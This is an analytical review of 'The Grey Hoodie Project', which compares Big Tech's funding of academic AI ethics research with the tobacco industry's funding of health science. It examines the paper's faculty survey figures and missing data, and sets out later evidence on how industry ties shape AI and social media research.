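# The Grey Hoodie Project: Big Tech Funding, Big Tobacco and the Independence of AI Research

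## The paper's argument and the evidence from tobacco history

Technology companies pay for a good deal of university research on artificial intelligence (AI), including research on the harm their own products might do. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare this arrangement with the tobacco industry's funding of health research in the second half of the twentieth century. They argue that an industry's money can shape what academics study, which academics become prominent and what advice governments hear. They think AI ethics, the study of AI's moral and social effects, now faces the pressure that research on smoking once faced.

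The authors are brothers. When they wrote the paper, Mohamed was a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Toronto and Moustafa was a graduate student at Harvard Medical School. They posted a first version online in September 2020, took it to a workshop that December at NeurIPS, the largest annual gathering of AI researchers, and published the final version in 2021 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. Mohamed had interned in 2017 at Google, one of the companies the paper discusses. According to *The paper has been very divisive*, Williams's (2021) interview for the New Statesman, he saw no malicious plan there but disliked the way executives handed the hardest staff questions to lawyers.

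"The Grey Hoodie Project" defines "Big Tech" as 14 companies: Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, Element AI and OpenAI. The authors chose them through discussions and a vote that included people outside the project, and left out some very large firms, including Oracle, Cisco and Netflix. They note that a longer list could only have raised their counts of funding ties.

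The argument depends on the idea of a conflict of interest, a situation in which a second interest, such as a funder's money, could make a researcher's judgement less reliable. A judge who owns shares in a company on trial has a conflict even if she rules fairly. Abdalla and Abdalla ask the reader to picture a conference of 10,000 health policy researchers, with the harms of smoking on the agenda and cigarette companies as the main sponsors. Public health researchers would not accept this, and the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests. Abdalla and Abdalla say that an ordinary machine learning conference matches this description, with AI in place of tobacco.

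The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a covert programme of the late 1980s in which the cigarette maker Philip Morris recruited European scientists to help it resist restrictions on smoking in public. Mohamed Abdalla explained in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), that computer scientists are more likely to wear grey hoodies than white coats.

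### How the tobacco companies used research

In 1952 Reader's Digest, then a leading source of medical information for the American public, published "Cancer by the carton", an article on the link between smoking and lung cancer. Demand for cigarettes fell, and the tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In 1954 they ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. The advertisement, reproduced in Frontline's *A Frank Statement*, opens with recent experiments on mice. The companies acknowledged that doctors of professional standing had done the experiments but denied that the work was conclusive. They also promised to cooperate closely with those responsible for protecting public health.

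Part of that promise was a new funding body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. Its stated purpose was to pay independent scientists to find out whether smoking caused disease. The health researcher Lisa Bero has spent much of her career studying the companies' internal papers. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, she writes that the companies set the body up for public relations, to persuade people that the hazards of smoking were unproven.

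To outsiders, the Council looked like a research charity. Respected scientists sat on its advisory board, and it paid for much good science. By 1986 it had provided more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. But most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. From 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions themselves, and between 1972 and 1991 the Council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects", which lawyers helped to choose, design and publicise. Law firms also paid for research directly, for example on whether genes, stress or low-protein diets might explain illnesses that other scientists attributed to smoking.

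In *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, Bero, Barnes, Hanauer and colleagues (1995) examined documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson and concluded that scientific merit had played little role in the choice of outside projects. They quote a 1978 memo in which the company's general counsel wrote that the Council began as a public relations effort and that its special projects had become a way to find scientists who might testify for the industry in lawsuits or before legislatures.

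A later body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, divided its work even more clearly between two programmes. Between 1989 and 1993 it awarded $11.2 million to projects that a scientific board had reviewed, and 70% of those projects concerned indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. A second board, made up of tobacco executives, awarded another $4 million, and almost two-thirds of its projects concerned second-hand smoke. The larger programme gave the Center a scientific reputation, and some of the executives' projects supplied data for government hearings.

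All this became public through lawsuits. Under American law, each side in a case can demand the other's relevant internal papers before trial. The tobacco companies resisted by claiming lawyer-client confidentiality, but the courts rejected the claim as an attempt to hide evidence of crime and fraud. In 1998 the companies settled with Minnesota, and then with the other states that had sued, and agreed to publish what they had handed over. This came to six million documents, or more than 35 million pages, according to WHO's *The Tobacco Industry Documents* (2002), a manual for searching them. In one document, from 1962, a senior scientist at R.J. Reynolds called the evidence against cigarette smoke "overwhelming". In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had deceived the public for more than 50 years. The judge also found that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents, according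 to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

### Four reasons to fund a university

Abdalla and Abdalla draw four goals from this history that an industry under attack can pursue by funding academics. It can make itself look socially responsible, influence what universities and their events do, influence what individual scientists study, and find sympathetic academics it can use. They then look for each goal in Big Tech's conduct.

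**Public image.** In a 1990 Mississippi trial over the harm cigarettes do, jurors saw, as evidence of good character, a list of all the universities and medical schools that the Council for Tobacco Research had supported. The Grey Hoodie Project's main comparison from technology is the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to study AI's effects on society and work out good practice. More than 100 organisations joined, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Amnesty International. The paper cites an article in The Intercept in which an MIT researcher complained that the ACLU, MIT and other non-profits had no power in the partnership, so their membership mainly lent the companies legitimacy. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, partly because it thought the partnership had failed to change its corporate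 members' behaviour. The partnership's director replied, in an interview with VentureBeat, that changing large companies takes time.

The partnership does resemble the Council, but only loosely. The Council gave out grants, and lawyers picked many of the recipients, whereas the partnership brings members together. The case against the partnership rests on what a few disappointed participants have said, which could mean that it is ineffective rather than a front.

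**Universities and their events.** Imperial Tobacco regularly sponsored an annual conference at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Law. It withdrew its sponsorship after law students helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. The Grey Hoodie Project describes this as retribution. In the podcast, Mohamed Abdalla said more generally that sponsors seldom need to withdraw funding, because organisers who fear losing it will censor themselves.

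For its evidence on technology, The Grey Hoodie Project counted conference sponsors and looked at who organised workshops. NeurIPS had at least two Big Tech companies at its highest tier of sponsorship every year from 2015, and more than five in some recent years. Over five years, all but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness had at least one organiser with a present or recent Big Tech affiliation, and the exception had the heads of AI at four big banks among its organisers. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, took money from Google in each of its first three years, and from Microsoft and Facebook in two of the three.

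These counts show that the companies were present and that the organisers had something to lose, but they include no case like Toronto's, in which a sponsor punished a host. NeurIPS included "The Grey Hoodie Project" in its programme, and in the same year began to require authors to state their financial conflicts. Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that health researchers had compared tobacco-sponsored symposia with independent ones, but that this was impossible in AI because no conference without Big Tech money existed. If he is right, the lack of such conferences makes the sponsorship hard to avoid and its effect hard to measure.

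**Research questions.** The lawyers who controlled tobacco grants rejected any proposal that treated nicotine as addictive or smoking as dangerous. They preferred research on the basic biology of cancer, which was respectable and did not involve cigarettes. The closest example from technology came to light after the paper's first version appeared. In December 2020, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" when they wrote about its technology. The paper's final version cites the report. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, left Google the same month. By her account, which Williams relates, Google fired her for resisting its efforts to quash her research on discrimination in AI language systems. Google said that it had accepted her resignation.

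Mohamed Abdalla remarked that these events had turned a theoretical paper into an applied one. That slightly overstates their relevance, because they concern Google's employees, whose publications the company controlled directly, while a professor with a Google grant has no manager there. The documents do establish a motive, since they show that Google cared enough about how research described its products to give instructions about tone.

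**Receptive academics.** The tobacco example is Project Whitecoat, which screened scientists carefully before recruiting them. *Influencing Science*, Tobacco Tactics' online reference page on the industry, quotes a British American Tobacco scientist's notes of a 1988 meeting in London at which Philip Morris explained the method. A couple of scientists in each country listed colleagues, ideally people with no earlier link to a tobacco company. The coordinators or the lawyers then asked the candidates whether they were interested in indoor air quality, without mentioning tobacco. They collected CVs and struck out "anti-smokers". The notes list 18 possible recruits, mostly at British universities. By 1990 Covington and Burling, the law firm that ran the project, was boasting that one of its consultants advised a House of Commons committee, another was an editor at The Lancet, and a third was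 studying pet birds as a cause of lung cancer.

The Grey Hoodie Project presents no evidence about technology companies that comes close to its evidence about tobacco. It cites The Intercept's report that Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, took advice on which academic AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. Foundations routinely take such advice, and this one was Schmidt's, not Google's. The paper also cites a professor who criticised antitrust action against Google in work that Google had indirectly funded, then joined the US competition regulator shortly before it dropped its case. Abdalla himself called this example weak. Google might have funded the professor because he already held that view, the funding might have led him to it, or neither might be true, and Abdalla said he had no proof of any of these.

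### What the files prove

Someone judging the Council for Tobacco Research from public facts alone in 1986 would have found a distinguished board, thousands of published papers and a good deal of sound science. Those facts were equally consistent with a sincere effort to learn the truth and a scheme to delay it. Only the companies' internal memos made it possible to tell which it was. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a later paper on the lessons of tobacco, dates the change in the public health field's attitude toward the companies to 1995, when researchers published the first studies of the internal documents. Until then, many campaigners and governments had treated the companies as partners and signed voluntary agreements with them.

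Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that no litigation had opened an archive on technology companies' dealings with academics comparable to the six million tobacco industry documents. The innocent appearance of a grant programme therefore proves little. But similar public conduct doesn't establish that the two industries share a private purpose, because the case against tobacco rested on internal documents. There had been scattered leaks from technology companies, including one in October 2020 of a document describing a Google plan to use "academic allies" against European proposals for more competition in digital advertising. That is much better evidence of intent than any count of sponsors, but it is a single document and concerns competition policy.

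The final version of "The Grey Hoodie Project" states that it makes no claim about intent. As Mohamed Abdalla explained in the podcast, the mechanism it relies on can work even if everyone involved is honest. The people who award a company's research grants have usually risen within it, so they tend to share its assumptions. They find proposals built on those assumptions more promising, and fund them. Academics need grants to get hired and then to get tenure, so they notice what wins money and adjust their questions a little before the next round. Abdalla added that a company may be happy to fund a token critic or two, since what matters is how many critics there are.

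This is a plausible account of how money could influence a field, and a better argument than the one the title suggests. It also makes the tobacco archive less useful to the paper than it first appears. The files contain many examples of lawyers deliberately influencing science, but much less evidence about whether funding changes a field when nobody is directing the research. They also can't show whether that has happened in AI ethics.

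### How the claims changed

Revisions to "The Grey Hoodie Project" between 2020 and 2021 mostly softened its wording. In the first abstract, Big Tech "is actively distorting" the academic landscape to suit its needs; in the last, it "can actively distort" it. The phrase "in a rigorous manner", which had described how the paper demonstrated Big Tech's effect on academia, was cut. A complaint about "group-think" among fairness researchers became one about a "concentration of influence", and a call for academics to view corporate initiatives "with cynicism" became a call to learn from other fields.

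The Grey Hoodie Project made one claim stronger in revision. It first said that its statistics demonstrated "a perceived, if not intended, conflict of interest", and the final version called this "a clear conflict". That is consistent with dropping its claims about motives and effects, because a conflict of interest exists whenever a second interest could sway someone. "Clear" is fair in the case of a professor who studies the social effects of AI on a current Google grant, but it fits badly with the paper's widest count, the much-quoted 97% of AI ethics faculty with any financial tie, which includes old internships and student fellowships. Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that he did not expect a Microsoft scholarship to alter a professor's research 20 years later. He had counted such ties as a sign of exposure to Silicon Valley's values, which is a different and vaguer worry.

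### Objections and replies

Early on, reviewers at another conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial", Williams reports. The authors reply that they accuse nobody. They think most academics are skilled and well-intentioned, and they locate the problem in the system that pays them. This is a sound reply, but the reviewers' reaction is easy to understand, because a court found the tobacco companies' research programme to be part of an actual conspiracy, and the authors named their paper after that programme's most secretive branch.

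Others objected that technology, unlike cigarettes, does a great deal of good. The Grey Hoodie Project agrees that most people consider Big Tech a net benefit to society, but replies that its executives owe shareholders the same duty to pursue profit that tobacco executives did, and that this duty creates the pressure on research. The benefits do not remove a conflict of interest, just as the value of a new drug does not remove the conflict of a doctor who takes money from its maker. They do make cutting ties harder, because a computer science department that refuses all contact with Big Tech may lose collaborators and equipment as well as funding, whereas a university that refuses tobacco money gives up only the money.

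Harm is also harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than lung cancer is to cigarettes. The Grey Hoodie Project acknowledges this difference and says that it uses the analogy deliberately, despite its imperfections. But the difference weakens the analogy more than the paper admits. Once scientists had established that second-hand smoke causes disease, researchers could measure the bias in tobacco-funded papers by checking their conclusions against that fact. Few questions in AI ethics have such a definite answer, so it will be difficult to tell whether industry money has biased the field.

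Some computer scientists argued that peer review was enough protection against industry influence. The Grey Hoodie Project replies that medicine and public health also have peer review, and that it did not protect them. This reply is the stronger argument, because reviewers can catch bad methods in the papers they receive but cannot see studies that were never proposed because nobody would fund them. Bero notes that industry sponsorship is associated with conclusions that favour the sponsor, but not consistently with poor methods.

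The Grey Hoodie Project openly gives two reasons for choosing tobacco as its comparison. Tobacco has a rich historical literature, which made it easier to know what to look for. Tobacco money also provokes a "negative gut reaction" that the paper wanted to exploit. Computer scientists who read early drafts had been defensive and could not see how funding might sway the direction of research. Readers engaged more critically when tobacco was brought up first.

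The tobacco comparison serves its historical purpose well, and the four goals came out of it. Its appeal to the gut is more doubtful. People recoil from tobacco money because they know what was in the companies' files and how many smokers died. A reader who feels the same way about Google's money is also judging the company's intent, which the authors say they are not asking readers to do. The appeal may well have won the paper attention, but it adds nothing to the evidence on technology companies, which consists of the counts, some leaks and an argument about incentives. The pharmaceutical industry would have been a closer comparison. It sells products that people need, it and academics depend on each other, and researchers have studied the effects of its money on science for decades without having to assume that anyone was lying.

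## How many AI academics had ties to technology companies

Abdalla and Abdalla looked for ties to technology companies among computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They excluded retired professors and anyone outside a tenure-track research post, which left 267 people. They then searched the professors' websites and CVs for links to the 14 companies on their Big Tech list.

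The Grey Hoodie Project asked whether each professor had ever won a grant or award from one of the companies, whether a company had paid for any of their doctoral or postdoctoral work, and whether they had ever worked for one, even as an intern, consultant or visiting researcher. It recorded each answer as yes or no, or as unknown if the professor had not published enough information to tell. A yes to the first question counts as direct funding, and a yes to any of the three counts as a financial tie.

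The survey also identifies two smaller groups. The AI faculty are the 135 professors whose department listed AI among their interests. The AI ethics faculty are the 49 who had written at least one paper on the ethics or social impact of AI since January 2015. The second group may therefore include people who mostly work on something else, and it leaves out philosophers, lawyers and sociologists who write about AI from other departments.

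| Faculty | Measure | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes, as a share of known answers | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science (267) | Direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| | Any financial tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| AI (135) | Direct funding | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| | Any financial tie | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56–93% |
| AI ethics (49) | Direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
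| | Any financial tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

The last column shows the share if every unknown answer were no and the share if every one were yes.

### The missing answers

The Grey Hoodie Project reports that 58% of AI ethics faculty had received direct funding (a grant or award) from technology companies and that 97% had some financial tie to them, but both percentages leave out the 16 of 49 professors whose answers were unknown. If none of those 16 had received direct funding, the share would be 19 of 49, or 39%. If all of them had, it would be 35 of 49, or 71%. The survey therefore establishes that most AI ethics faculty at these universities had some financial tie, since at least 32 of 49 (65%) did, but not that most had received direct funding.

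Abdalla and Abdalla print the low ends of these ranges, but not the high ends, next to their headline percentages for all faculty and for ethics faculty. Slashdot's *Many Top AI Researchers Get Financial Backing From Big Tech*, a summary of a WIRED article, reported that 58% of "faculty at four prominent universities" had received financial support from the 14 companies. It didn't mention the unknown answers or that the figure covered only AI faculty. Among all faculty in the survey, 52% of those with known answers had received direct funding, or 29% when those with unknown answers are included.

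It is hard to say which end of each range is nearer the truth. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), whose later study *The Elephant in the Room* also relied on CVs, warn that such gaps may not be random, because researchers with more industry ties might be less willing to publish their CVs, or more willing. Some gaps also depend on who does the search. When an extra person repeated the search for 20 researchers, the two searches agreed 85% of the time on whether someone had a company grant and 71% on whether someone had done a company internship. Most of the disagreements arose because one searcher found information the other had missed.

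Combining three questions also pushes the 97% figure up. A single internship on an otherwise bare web page is enough for a yes, but a no requires a known answer of no to all three questions. Professors with little on their web pages are therefore counted if they mention a tie and left out if they don't. At MIT, for example, two of the nine AI ethics professors were recorded as having no direct funding, but both became unknowns in the combined count, which has two yeses, no noes and seven unknowns.

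The count may also miss some ties, because Abdalla and Abdalla treated published CVs as complete. A professor who left a Google award off an otherwise full CV counts as a no. The ranges in the table assume that all the recorded answers are right, so the true shares could exceed even the high ends. It would be fair to say that at least 65% of ethics faculty, and possibly nearly all, had ties to technology companies. Even 65%, though less striking than 97%, is a large share of the people in these departments who study what AI does to society.

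### Ethics faculty and other AI faculty

AI faculty who had written about ethics were no more likely than AI faculty in general to have direct funding (19 of 33 and 48 of 83, both about 58%). Abdalla and Abdalla included the wider AI group because they suspected that the companies' general interest in AI might account for much of the funding, and on this measure it seems to account for all of it. The rate was lower among computer science professors outside AI, at 29 of 66, or 44%.

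Of the 33 ethics professors whose financial ties were known, 32 (97%) had a tie to a technology company, compared with 88% of AI faculty in general. At the general rate, 29 of the 33 would have had one, so the difference is about three people. That is too small to support a claim that companies sought out people who worked on ethics, especially since the ties of another 16 ethics professors were unknown.

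The survey therefore shows no sign that technology companies selected academics as carefully as the tobacco companies did, but the funding still creates a conflict of interest. A professor who studies the harms of facial recognition while holding an Amazon grant has the same conflict whether Amazon chose her for her views on ethics or for her work on image processing.

The paper's claim that 58% of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money" goes further than its data. The survey covered money won at any point in a professor's career, so someone who received one Microsoft award in 2004 and never applied again would count. "Are" is therefore wrong, and "looking" doesn't fit well either, since the survey left out people who had applied and failed. More accurately, 58% of those with known answers had at some time received a grant or award from one of the companies.

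The published results also give no dates or amounts, so a small prize from long ago counts the same as a current grant that pays for a laboratory. Google had the most recorded ties across the four departments, with 44, followed by Microsoft with 25, Amazon with 14, and IBM and Facebook with 13 each. If money did influence these departments, much of that influence would have come from Google.

### An error in the tables

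Abdalla and Abdalla break down each count by university, and one table appears to contain a copying mistake. In the table of AI faculty with any financial tie, the rows for Stanford and Berkeley are identical to those in the table for AI ethics faculty. Both tables show 9 yes, 0 no and 2 unknown for Stanford, and 14 yes, 1 no and 4 unknown for Berkeley. The rows for the four universities add up to 103 people, but the total row covers 135.

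The total is probably right, since it matches the number of AI faculty in the table on direct funding. If it is, and the Toronto and MIT rows are too, then Stanford and Berkeley together had 37 AI professors with a tie, 5 without one and 20 unknown. The 88% for AI faculty comes from the total row, so it would still be correct. The mistake doesn't affect the main ethics figures, because the rows in the ethics table add up correctly. The authors offered their data only on request, so a reader of the paper can't look up the correct rows.

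### The review of Nature and Science

Abdalla and Abdalla also examined who was shaping public discussion, which their survey of professors' funding didn't cover. They searched Nature and Science, two of the most prominent scientific journals, for commentary and perspective articles published after 2015, pairing "machine learning" with "fairness", "bias", "ethics", "racist" or "disparity" in five searches. Of the 68 results, 51 remained after they removed articles by the journals' own journalists, and they judged that 17 of these dealt with AI's effects on society. Ten of the 17, or 59%, had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to a Big Tech company.

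The paper describes this as 59% of the position papers "ever published" on the ethical and social impact of AI, which is a large overstatement. The search covered two journals and about five years, and it could miss an article that used the phrase "artificial intelligence" throughout, or one about privacy or jobs. A later paper, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), describes the 59% as a share of papers in "top AI journals", but neither Nature nor Science is an AI journal.

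The sample is also small, at seventeen articles, so a different judgement about one author could move the result by six percentage points. The measure again covers whole careers, and it counts an article if any of its authors had ties, which makes articles with many authors more likely to qualify. The review does show that people with industry ties were well represented in two journals that policymakers notice. It did not compare these articles with commentary on other subjects, or examine whether authors with ties wrote anything different from the others.

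### Counts of published papers

In a later and much larger study, Abdalla and colleagues examined 78,187 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They used software to look for authors who worked at any of 100 large technology companies. The share of papers with at least one such author rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022.

They also checked the CVs of 681 people who published at ACL, the main conference in natural language processing, in 2022, choosing one author at random from each paper. Of the faculty members with information online, 66% had received industry funding. The rate was 72% in the United States and 69% in China, but 38% in Europe. Ties were more common among students. Of those with information online, 74% had won a company scholarship or done a company internship, and the figure in Europe was 65%.

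These results make it unlikely that the four-university survey was a fluke, since the sample came from many more institutions and the share of faculty with funding was, if anything, higher. But the gap between Europe and the United States is a reason not to treat Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley as typical. All four have leading North American departments, and two are close to the companies' headquarters. The European students' figure may mean the gap is closing, although Abdalla and colleagues caution that a single conference can't establish a trend.

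Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found at least one industry-affiliated author on 16,226 of 58,687 natural language processing papers, or 27.65%. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022, and was still more than a third in 2024. It was highest at the most prestigious conferences. Over the whole period, it was 35% at EMNLP, a leading conference in the field, compared with 18% at workshops. Only 2.68% of all papers were written entirely by industry-affiliated authors.

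Abdalla and colleagues put the industry share of language-processing papers in 2022 at 14%, while Bosten and Kleinberg put it at 36%. Much of the difference probably comes from what they counted as industry. Abdalla and colleagues searched for 100 companies from a stock exchange list, which left out private firms such as OpenAI, and their software failed to extract some affiliations. Bosten and Kleinberg counted any employer that appeared to be a for-profit company, based on brand names and abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH". A small translation firm would count only in the second study. The higher figure better reflects how much of the field involves business, but it does not measure Big Tech's share.

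Bosten and Kleinberg say that every paper in their count contains a conflict of interest, because an academic who also holds a company post has one by definition. That is reasonable for academics with company posts, but the count also includes papers that a professor with no such post wrote with a company's employee. The professor may have gained data or computing power from the collaboration, or only a capable co-author.

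The rise may not have continued across AI as a whole. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among papers that reported experiments, the share with an industry author was higher at the end of the decade than at the start, but had fallen notably from a peak between 2018 and 2021. They suggest that companies may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products. If so, the falling share could reflect greater secrecy, and would be weak evidence of how much academics depended on the companies.

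### Affiliation and funding

An affiliation is the employer that an author lists on a paper. Affiliations are easy to count because they are printed on the first page, but they don't show whether a company funded a university author's work. If a professor uses a Google grant to write a paper with two of her students, all three list the university, so the paper counts as having no industry involvement in a study of affiliations. If she then writes a paper with a Google engineer but without Google money, it counts as an industry paper in the same study, although a survey of her grants would show nothing new.

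Gnewuch and Ruas counted declared funding instead, using the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. About 10% of the papers declared industry funding. The share peaked at 11% in 2020 and was 9% in 2022. These figures are lower than most of the affiliation counts, partly because a company's own researchers draw salaries and have no grant to acknowledge. They are also a minimum, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder and may not report free computing time or access to data as funding.

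Counts based on affiliation alone miss a grant that a professor received two years earlier for a different project, or an internship that an author has just finished. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found that company employees co-wrote only 8% of articles, but that 49% involved industry funding, collaboration or employment recent enough to require disclosure. If AI research is at all similar, these counts miss most of its ties to industry.

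## Whether industry ties change what researchers study and find

Even a complete count of researchers' industry ties would not show that the money had changed their research. A professor with a Google grant may write the same papers she would have written without it. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), Adrian Hernandez, a vice dean at Duke University's medical school, said that having an interest does not by itself create a conflict of interest. Institutions have to assess each interest as well as collect disclosures.

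Industry money could change what researchers conclude, what they choose to study, or whose work becomes prominent. Any of these could happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### Conclusions in health research

The best evidence on whether industry ties change researchers' conclusions comes from medicine. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found 106 review articles on passive smoking from 1980 to 1995 and checked whether the authors had links to the tobacco industry. The odds of concluding that passive smoking was harmless were 88 times higher for reviews by authors with such links, according to the BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*. A ratio of odds is larger than the matching ratio of percentages. If one in ten independent reviews had found no harm, for example, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that about nine in ten of the industry-linked reviews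 did.

Few of the 106 reviews were systematic, so their authors had a lot of freedom in choosing which studies to discuss. Three-quarters did not disclose their funding. But even this large gap does not show that money changed anyone's mind, because the tobacco companies recruited some scientists for views they already held.

Studies of e-cigarettes show a similar gap. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications, in which 95.1% of studies without financial conflicts found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those with tobacco industry funding. Some of that difference could be because researchers in the two groups studied different questions.

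For drugs and medical devices, the gap is much smaller. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Bero and others, combined the results of 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

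The sponsored studies did no worse than the others on the usual quality checks, and did better at concealing which patients received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, explains how a well-run trial can still favour its sponsor. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival, choose a dose that suits its own drug, or make the trial too short for side effects to appear. It can also leave trials with disappointing results unpublished.

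### Why the medical test does not transfer

These comparisons work because most clinical trial reports name the funder, and trials of similar drugs resemble one another. Trials also test whether a product works, so it is clear which answer the sponsor wants. A paper in AI ethics, however, might propose a definition of fairness, audit a hiring tool, or discuss who should answer for a mistake. If a Google-funded paper recommends that companies audit their own algorithms, it is hard to say whether that favours Google, because the recommendation treats the problem as serious but leaves the company in charge of the solution.

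Sorting the papers by funder would also be difficult. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) searched 10,772 conference papers from 2015 to 2019 and found an explicit statement about conflicts of interest in only three papers.

The size of the effect in medicine is also a poor guide to AI, because drug companies usually control the research they sponsor. Sismondo reports that 70–75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research firms rather than to independent researchers as grants. The companies and their contractors typically design the trial, analyse the data and draft the article. The figure of 1.27 therefore mostly reflects research that companies run themselves. The nearest equivalent in AI is a paper by Google's own staff, not one by a professor with a Google grant.

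### Study design at Meta

Some technology research tests for an effect, as a drug trial does, and a company's choices can matter in similar ways. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares the standards of proof in several studies by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In one internal study of well-being, Meta accepted a benefit as real if the probability of seeing such a result by chance was below 10%. Meta's work with outside academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter threshold and corrected for the number of outcomes tested. In one of those studies, leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The probability of such a result by chance was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so the study reported no significant effect, although the result would have met the threshold used in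 the well-being study.

The stricter rule is right for a study with many outcomes, so this comparison is more damaging to the well-being study than to the election study. The comparison also covers only a few papers, which critics of Meta chose.

Court documents that emerged in October 2026 give more direct evidence. O'Connor (2026), in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, quotes messages in which Meta's researchers complained that its lawyers were trying to "block or redesign" a study of young people with the University of Chicago. The researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve the study if it covered only social support and positive outcomes, and understood that the lawyers would reject any study that followed people over time. Other documents discuss working with the National Academy of Sciences on youth mental health, so that Meta could "get credit" for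 the research and "greatly shape" its questions.

O'Connor, a philosopher of science, co-wrote the 2025 paper, so she is hardly neutral. But the messages she quotes show lawyers interfering in a study with a university partner, which is closer to the tobacco lawyers' control of grants than anything in The Grey Hoodie Project. The messages show what these lawyers wanted, but not how the published research would have differed without their interference.

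### Industrial selection

A company can change what a field publishes without changing any researcher's mind, through a process that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe in a 2025 paper as industrial selection. The company funds honest scientists whose topics or methods already suit it and does not interfere with their work. The money helps them publish more, which helps them win promotion, and their approach becomes more prominent.

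Suppose that 100 researchers study the harm a social media platform does, and each publishes two papers a year. Half of them study users' choices, and 20% of their papers blame the platform's design. The other half study the design itself, and 60% of their papers blame it. The company then funds 25 of the researchers who study users' choices, and those 25 double their output.

Eventually all 100 researchers retire. Universities fill the posts in proportion to the papers each approach has been producing, so 60 go to people who study users and 40 to people who study design. The company again funds half of those who study users.

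| | Papers a year on users | Papers a year on design | Papers that blame the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company's money | 100 | 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| First generation, with funding | 150 | 100 | 90 of 250 (36%) |
| Second generation, with funding | 180 | 80 | 84 of 260 (32%) |

Nobody in this example has changed a view or altered a result, and every paper may be correct. More papers blame the design than before the company arrived, so someone looking for suppressed findings would not find any. But a government adviser who went by the balance of the literature would think the case against the platform had weakened. If the company stopped paying when the first generation retired, the share would stay at 36%, because the new researchers would still be split 60 to 40.

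The share shifts only because the company chooses which researchers to fund based on their approach. If it had spread its grants evenly between the two groups, the share would have stayed at 40%. The survey of four universities could not have detected this kind of selection among ethics faculty, because it recorded who had ties but not what their papers concluded.

A company can also fund sound research into other causes of the harm, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial distraction. Coca-Cola paid for research linking obesity to lack of exercise, and tobacco companies promoted research linking lung cancer to asbestos. Among technology companies, they cite a Facebook study that attributed polarisation more to users than to the algorithm, and work that Google, Facebook and Twitter supported on labels and prompts that discourage people from sharing false posts. Such prompts may well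 help, but the worry is that they take attention away from how the platforms choose what people see.

### Ties in social media research

Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked for signs of these effects in a 2026 study of social media research. They collected 295 articles by 1,210 authors from Science, Nature, PNAS and four related journals, and searched public records for the authors' links to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. A tie was disclosable if it fell within the journal's reporting period, which is three years at Nature, four at PNAS and five at Science.

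The search found ties for 49% of articles, but a reader could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20%. Among the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. Collaboration was the most common kind, so some authors may not have thought of an old paper with a Microsoft researcher as a competing interest. The search probably missed many ties. When the team checked editors' CVs, it found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

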